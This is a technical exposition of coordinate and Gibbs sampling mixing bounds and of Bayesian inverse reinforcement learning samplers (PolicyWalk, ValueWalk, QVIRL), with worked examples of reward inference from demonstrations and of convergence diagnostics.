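Proofs for other samplers often show that two nearby points have overlapping distributions after one step. Narayanan and Srivastava explain why this fails for coordinate moves. If two points differ in every coordinate, even slightly, their one-step distributions are at total variation distance 1, the maximum. They instead analyse a related chain that makes several moves at a time.

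Laddha and Vempala analyze single moves. For any split of the convex set into two parts, S and T, a point is called sticky if one step from it crosses to the other part with probability below 1/(2n). No line parallel to an axis can contain sticky points of both parts. The sampler picks the line's axis with probability 1/n, so if the line contains a sticky point of S, less than half of its length inside the set belongs to T. Likewise, if it contains a sticky point of T, less than half belongs to S. Both cannot be true, because S and T together cover the whole length.

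The sticky points of S and those of T are therefore "axis-disjoint", meaning that changing a single coordinate never takes a point from one group to the other. Every point that isn't sticky crosses with probability at least 1/(2n), so we still need to show that these points take up a reasonable share of the volume.

In a square, the bottom-left and top-right quarters are axis-disjoint, and the other two are left over. For a cube in n dimensions, Laddha and Vempala take the smaller of two axis-disjoint regions and sweep it across the full width of the cube along one axis. The swept region can't touch the other axis-disjoint region, so any volume it adds must be left over. The Loomis-Whitney inequality bounds a region's volume using the sizes of its shadows along the axes. Since the smaller region fills at most half the cube, the inequality implies that sweeping it along at least one axis adds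 at least (ln 2)/n times its volume. The left-over volume is therefore at least (ln 2)/n times that of the smaller region.

For other convex sets, the proof divides space into tiny cubes. If the smaller region only partly fills many of these cubes, the result for a single cube applies to each one. If it nearly fills most of them, the cluster of nearly full cubes has a large outer surface, and a sweep across that surface produces left-over volume in the neighbouring cubes. Cubes near the boundary stick out of the set, so the proof discards a thin outer layer. The resulting bound doesn't control very small regions, which is why the result needs a warm start. Narayanan and colleagues handle cold starts by using cubes that shrink towards the boundary.

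### Long sets at an angle to the axes

The ratio R²/r² measures how elongated a set is, but the number of steps also depends on the set's orientation. A long box aligned with the axes does not slow a coordinate sampler, because each move can cover the full range of a weight.

Laddha and Vempala show what happens otherwise with a skewed cylinder. Its first coordinate x₁ runs from 0 to D, and for each x₁ the other n − 1 coordinates lie in a ball of radius 1 centred at (x₁, 0, …, 0). So x₂ must stay within 1 of x₁, and the cylinder leans at 45 degrees. To travel along it, the sampler has to change x₁ and x₂ in turn.

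In high dimensions, x₁ can typically move by only about 1/√n in a step, because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The sampler also picks x₁ only once every n steps on average. A point can leave the lower half only if it is near the middle and the sampler picks x₁, so the conductance is at most 40/(n¹·⁵D). Hit-and-run, a related sampler that moves along a line in a random direction, has higher conductance.

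Hit-and-run needs at most on the order of n²D² steps from a warm start. Laddha and Vempala expect the coordinate sampler to need at least n³D² on the cylinder, but they don't prove it, and a rough count makes it doubtful. If each change in x₁ is about 1/√n, a random walk needs around nD² changes to cover a distance D. The sampler changes x₁ once every n steps, so the total is around n²D² steps, the same order as the hit-and-run bound. The cylinder example proves that coordinate moves can have a narrower bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much longer they take to mix.

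Two weights are enough to produce a serious delay. Return to the person who values a clean pan at w₁ and an ironed shirt at w₂. They prefer one pan to one shirt, but prefer 101 shirts to 100 pans, so

w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 1.01w₂.

The admissible weights form a thin wedge along the diagonal of the box from 0 to 1. With w₂ fixed at 0.1, w₁ can only move between 0.1 and 0.101, and then w₂ can only move by about 1 per cent. A sweep updates both weights and changes their size by a random factor very close to 1. Starting with both weights at 0.1, the sampler needs about 42,000 sweeps on average before they first reach 0.2. Half of the wedge's area lies where w₂ is below about 0.71, and one step leaves that half with a probability of only about 1 in 600. R²/r² is about 9,000 for the wedge, compared with 0.67 for the whole square.

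Sampling w₂ and the ratio q = w₁/w₂ removes the difficulty. Given w₂, the ratio is uniform between 1 and the smaller of 1.01 and 1/w₂. Given the ratio, w₂ can be anything from 0 to 1/q, so the sampler can cross the whole wedge in one move. The density of w₂ must be proportional to w₂, because a fixed range of ratios covers more area when w₂ is large. The sampler can get this density by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting w₂ = √u/q. Leaving out the square root would make the draw of w₂ uniform, which would produce small weights too often.

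The difference w₁ − w₂ would also work in place of the ratio. That change of variables is linear, so a uniform distribution stays uniform and needs no correction.

### Smooth targets

Much stronger guarantees hold for distributions that are smooth and strongly log-concave. A target density exp(−U(w)) is of this kind if the curvature of U is at least λ > 0 and at most L in every direction. Its condition number κ = L/λ is 1 for a perfectly round Gaussian and large for a narrow ridge. A Gaussian prior on the weights, combined with a logistic model of a person's answers, gives a smooth and strongly log-concave posterior.

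Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella (2026), in *Entropy contraction of the Gibbs sampler under log-concavity*, measure progress by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over points drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. They prove that each update of a randomly chosen block of weights multiplies the divergence by at most

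1 − 1/(κM),

where M is now the number of blocks, no longer the warm-start constant. If the sampler redraws ten weights one at a time and κ is 100, this factor is 0.999. About 4,600 steps, or 460 updates per weight, cut the divergence a hundredfold. From a start that gives no region more than twice its target probability, about 3,500 steps guarantee a total variation distance below 0.1. The corresponding figure for convex sets was 10¹⁸.

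The result is also close to the best possible, since for Gaussian targets the true contraction rate is at most twice as fast. A finer version replaces κ with κ*, which is never larger, and rescaling a single weight doesn't change it. For two Gaussian weights with correlation ρ above zero, κ* = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 100 at a correlation of 0.99. For hit-and-run with d weights, Ascolani and colleagues prove a factor of the same form, 1 − 1/(κd), so on these targets the bounds give no reason to prefer random directions.

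If a Metropolis-Hastings step replaces the exact draw and multiplies the divergence within the full conditional by at most 1 − β, the guarantee requires 1/β times as many steps. When λ is zero, the guarantee is much weaker because the bound on the divergence falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

The theorem does not cover the uniform distribution on a polytope, because U is flat inside the polytope, so λ is zero, and jumps to infinity at the boundary, so no finite L exists. A Gaussian prior makes λ positive, and the finer version of the theorem allows jumps at the boundary if each constraint involves only one block. When the sampler redraws one weight at a time, this permits limits such as 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ 1 but excludes constraints such as w₂ ≤ w₁, which involve two weights.

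The formula can be very misleading when this condition is ignored. Suppose an observer puts a round Gaussian prior on the two weights and keeps the thin wedge as a hard constraint. The prior alone has κ = 1, so with two blocks the formula gives a hundredfold reduction in seven steps, but the sampler would move along the wedge by only about 1 per cent at a time.

The observer could soften the edge, for example by giving the answer w₁ ≥ w₂ a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−100(w₁ − w₂))). The theorem then applies to that constraint, but L is about 5,000 when each weight has a prior variance of 1. L grows with the square of the steepness, so the guarantee disappears as the soft edge approaches a hard one.

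### Targets with more than one peak

A log-concave density has a single peak, perhaps with a flat top, and many posteriors over rewards do not have this form. Goyal and colleagues first published bounds for a wider class of targets in 2025. Their bounds require that the target satisfy a Poincaré inequality and that each full conditional change gradually as the other weights change. In its usual form, a Poincaré inequality limits the variance of any function of the weights to a constant times its average squared slope. This rules out a complete gap between two parts of a distribution, because a function could take a different constant value on each side and change only inside the gap, where the distribution has no probability. Its variance would be positive but its average squared slope would be zero.

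Under these conditions, the number of steps is polynomial in the number of weights if the constants stay fixed, whether the sampler picks weights at random or takes them in turn. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose for Gaussians and other strongly log-concave targets, where the contraction theorem gives much tighter bounds. Their results are for distributions spread over all of space, and they leave open whether the underlying inequalities still hold when a many-peaked distribution is cut off at a boundary.

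The constants can grow with the number of weights, as they do in one of the paper's examples, an equal mixture of two round Gaussians with variance 1, centred at (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1). With ten weights, the sum of the weights in the first Gaussian has mean 10 and standard deviation 3.2. To move to the other peak, the sampler has to pass through points where the sum is near zero, and only about 0.08 per cent of the first Gaussian's probability lies where the sum is below zero. With 100 weights, that fraction is below 10⁻²³. The theorem still applies, but the constant in the Poincaré inequality grows exponentially with the number of weights, and the number of steps in the bound grows with it.

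Hard constraints can split the admissible set into regions that the sampler cannot move between. Suppose the person says that they care about either both chores or neither, and the observer takes this to mean that w₁ and w₂ are both above 0.6 or both below 0.4. The admissible set is then two squares at opposite corners of the box. A sampler at (0.2, 0.3) can redraw w₁ only below 0.4, because w₂ is below 0.4, and the same limit applies to w₂. It will never reach the other square, however long it runs. Each square holds half of the probability, but every sample would come from the square where the run began.

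A non-convex set doesn't always have this problem, because a coordinate sampler only needs some chain of single-coordinate moves that stays inside the set. In the earlier example of the bakery, café and bank, the rewards (2, −2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1) both explain the left turn, but the point halfway between them does not. The sampler can still get from the first to the second by raising the café to 2 and then lowering the bakery to −2.

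### Changing the moves

The most direct way to handle a long, slanted set is to change variables. A common method is to estimate the covariance of the weights from a short trial run, then transform the weights so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For a convex set, Laddha and Vempala note that a suitable linear transformation reduces R to the order of √n while the set still contains a unit ball.

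Ascolani and colleagues show that an invertible transformation of each weight separately, such as a change of units, leaves the sampler's rate of convergence unchanged, so a useful transformation has to mix the weights. Narayanan and Srivastava point out that mixing gives up the original axes, and they expect coordinate moves to be most useful where those axes have a meaning of their own. Mixing can also slow each update, because constraints that each involved only a few weights may involve all of them after the transformation. A trial run that has covered only 5 per cent of the wedge's length can also give a misleading covariance, because it describes only that short piece.

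Another option is to redraw strongly related weights together as a block. Putting w₁ and w₂ in one block removes the problem in the wedge completely, because the sampler can draw a uniform point in a triangle directly. It also lets the sampler move between the two squares. For smooth targets, the contraction factor improves as the number of blocks falls. But the user has to know which weights to group, and drawing from a large block can be as hard as the original sampling problem.

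Hit-and-run needs no such knowledge. In the wedge, a random direction comes close enough to the diagonal roughly once in 300 steps, and one such move can cover much of the wedge's length. With more weights, useful directions become rarer. Hit-and-run can also jump between the two squares if the program finds both intervals where the line crosses the set. But its updates take more computation. Laddha and Vempala put the overhead per update at order n for a coordinate move and n² for earlier methods, and they cite volume-computing software in which the coordinate version was significantly faster. The better mixing bound for hit-and-run therefore doesn't show which sampler will finish first on a given problem.

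Interior-point walks, which sample from polytopes, adapt each proposal to the nearby walls. Narayanan and colleagues mention one of these, the Dikin walk, which Kannan and Narayanan analysed in 2012. It proposes a point from an ellipsoid around the current one, short towards a nearby wall and long parallel to it. A linear change of variables stretches the ellipsoid and the polytope together, so a thin wedge is no harder to sample than a wide triangle. However, each step takes much more computation. On the 16 × 16 grid with 256 weights and about 1,500 constraints, computing the ellipsoid takes on the order of 100 million multiplications, while finding the range for a coordinate move takes 1,500 divisions. Like the other samplers that make small moves, the Dikin walk can't cross a gap.

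### Checking a run

In practice, people judge a sampler by its output, usually starting by running several chains from widely separated points and comparing their averages and spreads. If the mean of w₁ is 0.2 in one chain and 0.8 in another, at least one chain has not converged.

Agreement between chains is weaker evidence than disagreement because all of them may miss the same region, for example if they all start from the centre that the linear program returns. Random starts help, but with two equal squares, four chains still have a 1 in 8 chance of all starting in the same one. If the second region holds only 5 per cent of the volume, all four miss it 81 per cent of the time. Even when the chains land in different regions, the number in each reflects where they started and doesn't estimate the regions' probabilities.

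Effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give an average of the same accuracy. For T draws it is

T / (1 + 2 Σ ρₖ),

where ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the wedge, a million sweeps contain only about a dozen effective draws of w₂. The same run contains nearly a million effective draws of the ratio w₁/w₂, because the sampler redraws the ratio afresh in almost every sweep. If the observer only wants to know how many shirts a pan is worth, the slow movement along the wedge does no harm. The observer should therefore compute the effective sample size separately for each quantity that will go into a decision.

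Programs estimate these correlations from the run itself, so the estimates can't account for regions the chain hasn't visited. A chain confined to one of the two squares samples that square perfectly, and its effective sample size will be high even though it never reaches the other. The same can happen with the mixture of Gaussians if the run ends before the chain first crosses between them.

Testing the sampler on sets with known means catches other kinds of error. The triangle in the earlier example has mean (2/3, 1/2). In higher dimensions, if 256 weights are non-negative and sum to at most 1, each has a mean of 1/257. A sampler that gets these means wrong after a long run probably has a bug or mixes slowly. Even a sampler that passes these tests may fail on a real set of admissible reward functions, which can be far thinner.

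In a more realistic test, the tester draws "true" weights from the prior, simulates a person's answers, runs the sampler on those answers, and records where each true weight ranks among the draws. If the sampler works correctly, the ranks should be evenly spread over many repetitions. This tests the sampler on sets with realistic shapes, but every repetition needs a full run, and a shape that the prior rarely produces may never come up.

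## Sampling rewards from imperfect demonstrations: PolicyWalk and ValueWalk

A person steering the household robot will sometimes rush by mistake. If the observer treats them as a softmax demonstrator, a mistaken choice makes their true reward less probable but does not rule it out. The softmax likelihood takes more computation than Ng and Russell's inequalities. The inequalities use only the values of the observed policy, but the likelihood uses Q*, so the sampler needs the solution of the decision process at every reward it evaluates. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk reduce this computation in different ways.

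### Two versions of the likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir give the probability of seeing action a in state s as exp(βQ*(s, a))/Z and multiply these terms over all the observed choices. They treat Z as a constant, so it drops out of the posterior and the log-likelihood is β times the sum of the observed Q-values. Later papers, including Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2007 paper with a different formula:

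P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. The denominator now depends on the reward. It has to, because no fixed Z can make the probabilities of the actions add up to one for every reward.

The two versions can lead to very different conclusions. With γ = 0.9, the robot's Q-values in the kitchen are 1.9w₁ for careful and 1.18w₁ + 0.18w₂ for rush. Suppose β = 1, both weights are uniform between −10 and 10, and the person chooses careful once. With a constant Z, the likelihood is proportional to exp(1.9w₁). It does not contain w₂, so the observer learns nothing about how much the person minds spills. The posterior mean of w₁ is about 9.5, which implies that the person strongly likes waiting. If the person had chosen rush, the mean would still be about 9.2, because a constant Z favors reward functions that give the chosen action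 a high Q-value, whichever action that is.

The per-action softmax depends only on the difference between the Q-values, 0.72w₁ − 0.18w₂, so adding the same amount to both has no effect. An implementation should use the per-action softmax. The constant Z matters below because Ramachandran and Amir's mixing theorem relies on it.

### How PolicyWalk moves

PolicyWalk moves over a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ.

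1. Pick a random grid point R and find its best policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to better actions until no switch helps.
2. Propose a neighbour R̃ by adding δ to the reward of one randomly chosen state or subtracting δ from it.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃. If no action beats the one π chooses in any state, π is still optimal and these Q-values are Q*. Otherwise, run policy iteration again, starting from π.
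4. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | O)/P(R | O)}, or else stay at R and count it again. Return to step 2.

Most of the computational saving comes in step 3. For a fixed policy, the state values are (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, which is linear in the reward, so changing one state's reward by δ adds δ times one column of the inverse matrix to the values. With 256 states, that takes 256 multiplications. When the best policy changes, Ramachandran and Amir expect it to change only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration should find the new one.

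The same steps work on feature weights. With δ = 1, suppose the robot's observer has seen one careful choice and the sampler is at (−1, −5), where that choice has probability 0.545. At (−1, −4) the two actions tie, so the sampler accepts a move there with probability 0.5/0.545, or 0.92. If it next proposes (−1, −3), rushing becomes the better action, so the sampler updates its stored policy and accepts the move with probability 0.455/0.5, or 0.91.

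PolicyWalk is a coordinate-wise Metropolis-Hastings method. Like a Gibbs sampler, it changes one component at a time, but a Gibbs step would redraw the component from its full conditional distribution. Here that distribution is the prior multiplied by one softmax term for each observed choice, and the Q-values in those terms change slope wherever the best policy changes. In general, it has no closed form. A program could approximate it by evaluating the posterior at every grid value of the component, but with rewards between −10 and 10 and δ = 0.1, a single redraw would take 201 evaluations, many of which may need planning.

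PolicyWalk evaluates one new reward per step, but its moves are short. A random walk needs roughly 200², or 40,000, changes to one component to cross 200 grid intervals. With 256 states, PolicyWalk proposes a change to any given component once every 256 steps on average, so crossing the range takes about ten million steps.

### The rapid-mixing theorem

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk can mix rapidly under restrictive conditions. If the process has N states, the prior is uniform over reward functions with values between −Rmax and Rmax, and Rmax = O(1/N), then PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

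The proof uses a result from Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*, a conference paper that Ramachandran and Amir's reference list dates to 1993. Let f be the logarithm of the target density on a cube in n dimensions whose sides run from −d to d. Suppose f changes by at most A times the largest change in any coordinate, and is close to concave in the sense that

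f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) − b

for all points x and y and every λ between 0 and 1. The walk then needs on the order of n²d²A²e²ᵇ log(1/ε) steps. If b is zero, f is concave. If b is large, the exponential makes the bound useless.

Because the rewards are bounded by Rmax, no Q-value can exceed Rmax/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the log-likelihood of k observed choices stays within ±βkRmax/(1 − γ). It therefore deviates from concavity by at most b = 2βkRmax/(1 − γ). The proof uses N in place of k, so the theorem also assumes that the number of observations grows no faster than the number of states.

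So Rmax must shrink as the number of states, N, grows. With 256 states, 256 observations, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 10, b is 51,200, and e²ᵇ has more than 44,000 digits. With Rmax = 1/N and one observation per state, b is 20 for every N. The bound is then polynomial, although the O-notation omits a constant factor of e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Shrinking the box changes the posterior, although Ramachandran and Amir say that it is "not really a restriction" because multiplying the rewards by a constant after computing their mean doesn't change the best policy. The likelihood depends on β times the reward, so shrinking the box while β stays fixed has the same effect as keeping the box and dividing β by the same factor, which means the observer assumes a much more erratic person. With 256 states and Rmax = 1/256, the Q-values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most about 0.07. Under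 the per-action softmax, a person choosing between two actions would then pick the better one at most 52 per cent of the time, however strong their preference.

Such choices contain little information about the reward. Under the theorem's conditions, with β = 1, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1/N and one observation per state, the log-likelihood varies by at most 20 over the whole box. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is therefore at most 20, and because the prior treats the states as independent, the divergences for the individual states also sum to at most 20. The average total variation distance between a state's posterior and its prior is then at most 0.20 with 256 states and at most 0.02 with 25,600. The theorem thus guarantees rapid mixing for posteriors that are close to the prior in most states. Raising β in proportion to N would make the observations informative again,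 but b would grow with N and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The argument has two smaller gaps. To bound A, the proof divides the largest difference in f by the width of the box, but this ratio doesn't limit the slope between nearby points. A direct argument gives a bound of the same order, since changing every reward by at most h changes a Q-value by at most h/(1 − γ). The theorem also leaves out the grid spacing, although halving a random walk's step length roughly quadruples the number of steps it needs.

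### Why the posterior can have several peaks

For rewards of ordinary size, the posterior can be far from log-concave. The reason is that Q* is the highest Q-value any policy can achieve:

Q*(s, a) = max over π of Q^π(s, a).

Each Q^π is linear in the reward, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so its graph bends upwards. Choi and Kim prove this convexity, and also that Q* has a gradient almost everywhere. With a constant Z, the log-likelihood is a sum of convex functions, so under a uniform prior the most probable reward includes a corner of the box. With the per-action softmax, the log-likelihood of one choice is

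βQ*(s, a) − log Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)).

Both terms are convex, and a difference of convex functions can bend either way.

The problem does not arise for the robot, because its only choice is in the kitchen, so its Q-values are linear in the weights and its softmax log-likelihood is concave. It does arise in the earlier example of the person who turns left towards a bakery and a café when turning right leads to a bank. Turning left is worth the larger of the bakery's and the café's rewards. Ignoring discounting and taking β = 1, the rewards (2, −2, 1) for bakery, café and bank give a left turn a probability of 0.73, and so do (−2, 2, 1). Halfway between them, at (0, 0, 1), the probability is 0.27. After ten left turns, the likelihood at the halfway point is about 22,000 times lower than at either end.

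With a uniform prior, a coordinate sampler can avoid this low region by the route described earlier, which passes through high rewards for both. A Gaussian prior makes such rewards less likely and can produce separate peaks. If each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior after ten left turns has one peak where the person likes the bakery and another where they like the café. Along the best route between them, the density only falls to about 71 per cent of its value at the peaks, so a sampler would cross easily. In larger problems, several later choices can each offer competing explanations, and the routes between them may not be as easy to cross.

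Choi and Kim look for the single most probable reward by following the gradient of the posterior, and they note that this finds only a local peak unless the posterior has a suitable shape. A sampler is meant to visit all the peaks in proportion to their probability, which takes much longer. Choi and Kim's gridworld comparisons include results for Ramachandran and Amir's method on problems with up to 256 weights, but not on those with 576 and 1,024 weights, which the gradient method handled.

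### Early tests of PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. Some demonstrations came from a learning program stopped shortly before it reached the best policy, and others from an agent that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. Neither demonstrator was built to follow the softmax rule that PolicyWalk assumes, so the method worked despite some mismatch.

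Ramachandran and Amir also compared the sampled rewards for a 16-state process with rewards that had produced the same trajectory in simulation. Scatter plots for two states looked similar, which is useful evidence, but a plot of two components can't reveal errors in how the other 14 vary together. The paper gives no running times or convergence diagnostics, so it is hard to judge whether the chains on 1,000 states had come close to the posterior.

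Another experiment used adventure games, in which a state might record whether the player holds a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in one such fact often have similar rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir used an Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states. The Ising prior gave significantly lower errors than uniform or Gaussian priors. A prior like this adds little work to PolicyWalk, because changing one state's reward affects only the terms that link it to its neighbours.

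### Sampling values instead of rewards

Getting from rewards to Q* requires planning, but getting from Q* to rewards takes one pass through the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′. ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposes Q-values and computes the rewards they imply. The likelihood comes directly from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, so the program never has to solve the decision process.

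When the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk can sample the state values instead. Suppose it proposes −1.9 for the robot's kitchen, −1 for the hallway, −6 for a spill and 0 for delivered. From the kitchen, careful leads to a next value of −1 and rush to an average of 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Careful has the higher next value, so the kitchen's reward must be −1.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = −1. The hallway's reward is −1 and the spill's is −6, so these values correspond to reward weights of (−1, −5).

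If ValueWalk had proposed a value of −2.5 for the kitchen, the kitchen's reward would be −1.6 and the hallway's would still be −1. The two states have identical features, so no pair of weights can give them different rewards. Sampling state values freely therefore suits problems in which every state has its own unknown reward. When a few feature weights determine the rewards of many states, most proposed values would not correspond to any weights.

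A change of variables also changes densities, as in the thin wedge of the previous section. If P̄ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the best policy, then R = (I − γP̄)Q, and the prior density of Q is

p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄)Q) det(I − γP̄).

The determinant is always positive and changes only when the best policy changes, so the program can store it. *Walking the Values* reports that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference in practice. To make the calculation differentiable, the implementation replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a softmax average. The determinant is then approximate, because it ignores how the averaging weights change with Q.

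ValueWalk needs these derivatives for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the gradient of the posterior to make long moves. The sampler treats the current point as a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log-posterior. It gives the ball a random push, follows its frictionless path in small steps, and then applies a Metropolis-Hastings test to correct for the error those steps introduce. A variant called the no-U-turn sampler stops each path when it begins to double back. Because all the Q-values change together, the sampler can move along a narrow region of high probability that isn't aligned with the coordinate axes, which would slow a method that changes one coordinate at a time.

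### What ValueWalk gains on small grids

The first test was a 3 × 3 gridworld with a goal worth 10 and an obstacle worth −30. Each reward had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the demonstrations contained 50 steps. ValueWalk collected 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps, while PolicyWalk, whose successive samples are much more alike, collected a million. Statistical tests on the nine rewards found no significant differences between the two sets of samples. This is good evidence that both samplers worked here, since they use different calculations to sample from the posterior.

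To separate the two improvements, the researchers also gave PolicyWalk gradient-guided moves while leaving it in reward space. They measured the seconds each method took per effective sample:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradient-guided moves | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, adding gradients made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and moving to value space made sampling another 24 times faster. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples would take the original PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. The gap would probably be smaller with only a few reward weights.

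The samples also showed why a single reward estimate would mislead. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the person might head there because they value it or because they want to escape unpleasant squares. The goal's reward could be slightly negative, but only when other rewards were negative too. Some pairs of rewards were tightly correlated, and some joint distributions had sharp edges that no Gaussian could reproduce.

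### Continuous states

A continuous state space has too many states to store a separate value for each, so ValueWalk represents the Q-function with a small neural network and samples the network's parameters. *Walking the Values* tested this on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The networks ranged from a single layer of 8 units to two layers of 24.

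The main comparison was with AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021. AVRIL uses variational inference, which chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member that best approximates the posterior. It gives the rewards a Gaussian distribution but learns only one estimate of the Q-function. Both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so. With very little data on the landing task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions on new trajectories an average log-probability of about −10. This corresponds to a probability of 0.00005, compared with 0.25 for a uniformly random choice among the four actions.

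ValueWalk's runs took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. They also lacked some of the guarantees of the finite version. Information about next states came only from recorded trajectories, so the program used a single observed successor instead of the average in the Bellman equation. It also left out the determinant, which has no direct counterpart when the number of network parameters differs from the number of rewards. The paper therefore calls the target an approximate posterior. Its pseudocode for the continuous case also omits the discount factor, so an implementation should follow the equation in the text.

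### Published diagnostics

For the 3 × 3 gridworld, *Walking the Values* reports that R̂ was at most 1.01 for every reward. R̂ compares the spread of the pooled draws from all chains with the average spread within a chain. If the chains have settled in different places, the pooled spread is larger and R̂ rises above 1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) proposes an improved version of R̂ and also recommends diverse starting points. Diverse starting points are important when learning from demonstrations because the posterior over rewards can have several peaks.

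Computing R̂ on the neural networks' parameters would be misleading. Reordering the 8 hidden units of the smallest network leaves its Q-function unchanged, so each function has 40,320 equivalent sets of parameters, and two chains could sample different parameters but support the same conclusions about the person. Comparing the chains' Q-values or rewards at chosen states avoids this problem.

Later work has used much shorter runs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to choose which situations a person should demonstrate next. After each new demonstration, the sampler restarts with 100 warm-up steps, draws 200, 500 or 1,000 samples depending on the environment, and keeps every other one. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws 200 samples and usually keeps 50. Both papers use PolicyWalk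 with gradient-guided moves on a structured environment, and ValueWalk where each state has its own random reward.

Fifty independent draws are enough for a rough average. They estimate a probability of one half with a standard error of 7 percentage points, which may be adequate for ranking possible demonstrations. They are too few to capture rare but serious possibilities reliably, since an event with a probability of 2 per cent would be missing from more than a third of sets of fifty draws.

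### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Both 2025 papers tested the earlier variational method and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for choosing demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, a successor that keeps ValueWalk's focus on Q-values but does not use sampling during training. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a set of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with the others. Together, these outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values.

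Passing this distribution through the Bellman equation is difficult because the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a 1961 approximation that calculates the mean and variance of the maximum of two variables, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats the step with each remaining action. The implied distribution over rewards is then also Gaussian. Training adjusts the network to make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior.

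Bajgar and colleagues tested this approximation using ValueWalk as the reference. They generated 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld. If a posterior is correct, the true reward should fall inside its 90 per cent interval 90 per cent of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained the true reward 88.8 per cent of the time, QVIRL's 90.1 per cent and AVRIL's 52.1 per cent. ValueWalk's shortfall is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance alone. The softmax average or the limited number of draws may explain it.

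Good intervals for individual rewards do not guarantee that the joint distribution is right. QVIRL's predicted action probabilities still differed from ValueWalk's by an average total variation distance of 0.21, only a modest improvement on AVRIL's 0.25. But QVIRL's policies were much better than AVRIL's. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the average reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

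QVIRL also works on problems far too hard for the samplers. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on two Atari games from raw screen images, which they describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a leading method that learns a single Q-function. In continuous problems, though, QVIRL needs an extra setting for how much weight the prior gets relative to the demonstrations, which Bayes' rule fixes in the finite case. The Atari scores show that QVIRL can imitate an expert well, but no reference samples exist for these games to check whether its range of rewards is as wide as it should be.

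## Sampling hidden variables along with the reward

PolicyWalk and ValueWalk don't use Gibbs steps, because under the softmax likelihood the full conditional of a reward component usually has no closed form. Other unknowns in the same problem can be much easier to redraw. An observer may not know what the person received for each action, which of several people gave a demonstration, or what someone did while out of sight. Once the reward is fixed, each of these often has a simple distribution over a few possible values. A Gibbs sampler can therefore alternate between the hidden variable h and the reward:

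h ~ P(h | R, O)
R ~ P(R | h, O).

In the long run, the pairs (R, h) follow their joint posterior. If the observer ignores h, the draws of R follow P(R | O), which accounts for every possible value of h.

### Payments the observer did not see

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) applies this idea to a person whose rewards are random. In its experiments, each visit to state s gives a reward of 1 with probability R(s) and 0 otherwise. The observer sees the states and actions at times 1 to T, but not the rewards r₁ to r_T. The person knows the average rewards, plans with them, and follows the softmax rule with parameter β. The observer knows neither the average rewards nor β. Let L(R, β) be the probability of all the observed actions under the per-action softmax. The prior for each R(s) is uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior density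 of β is e^(−β).

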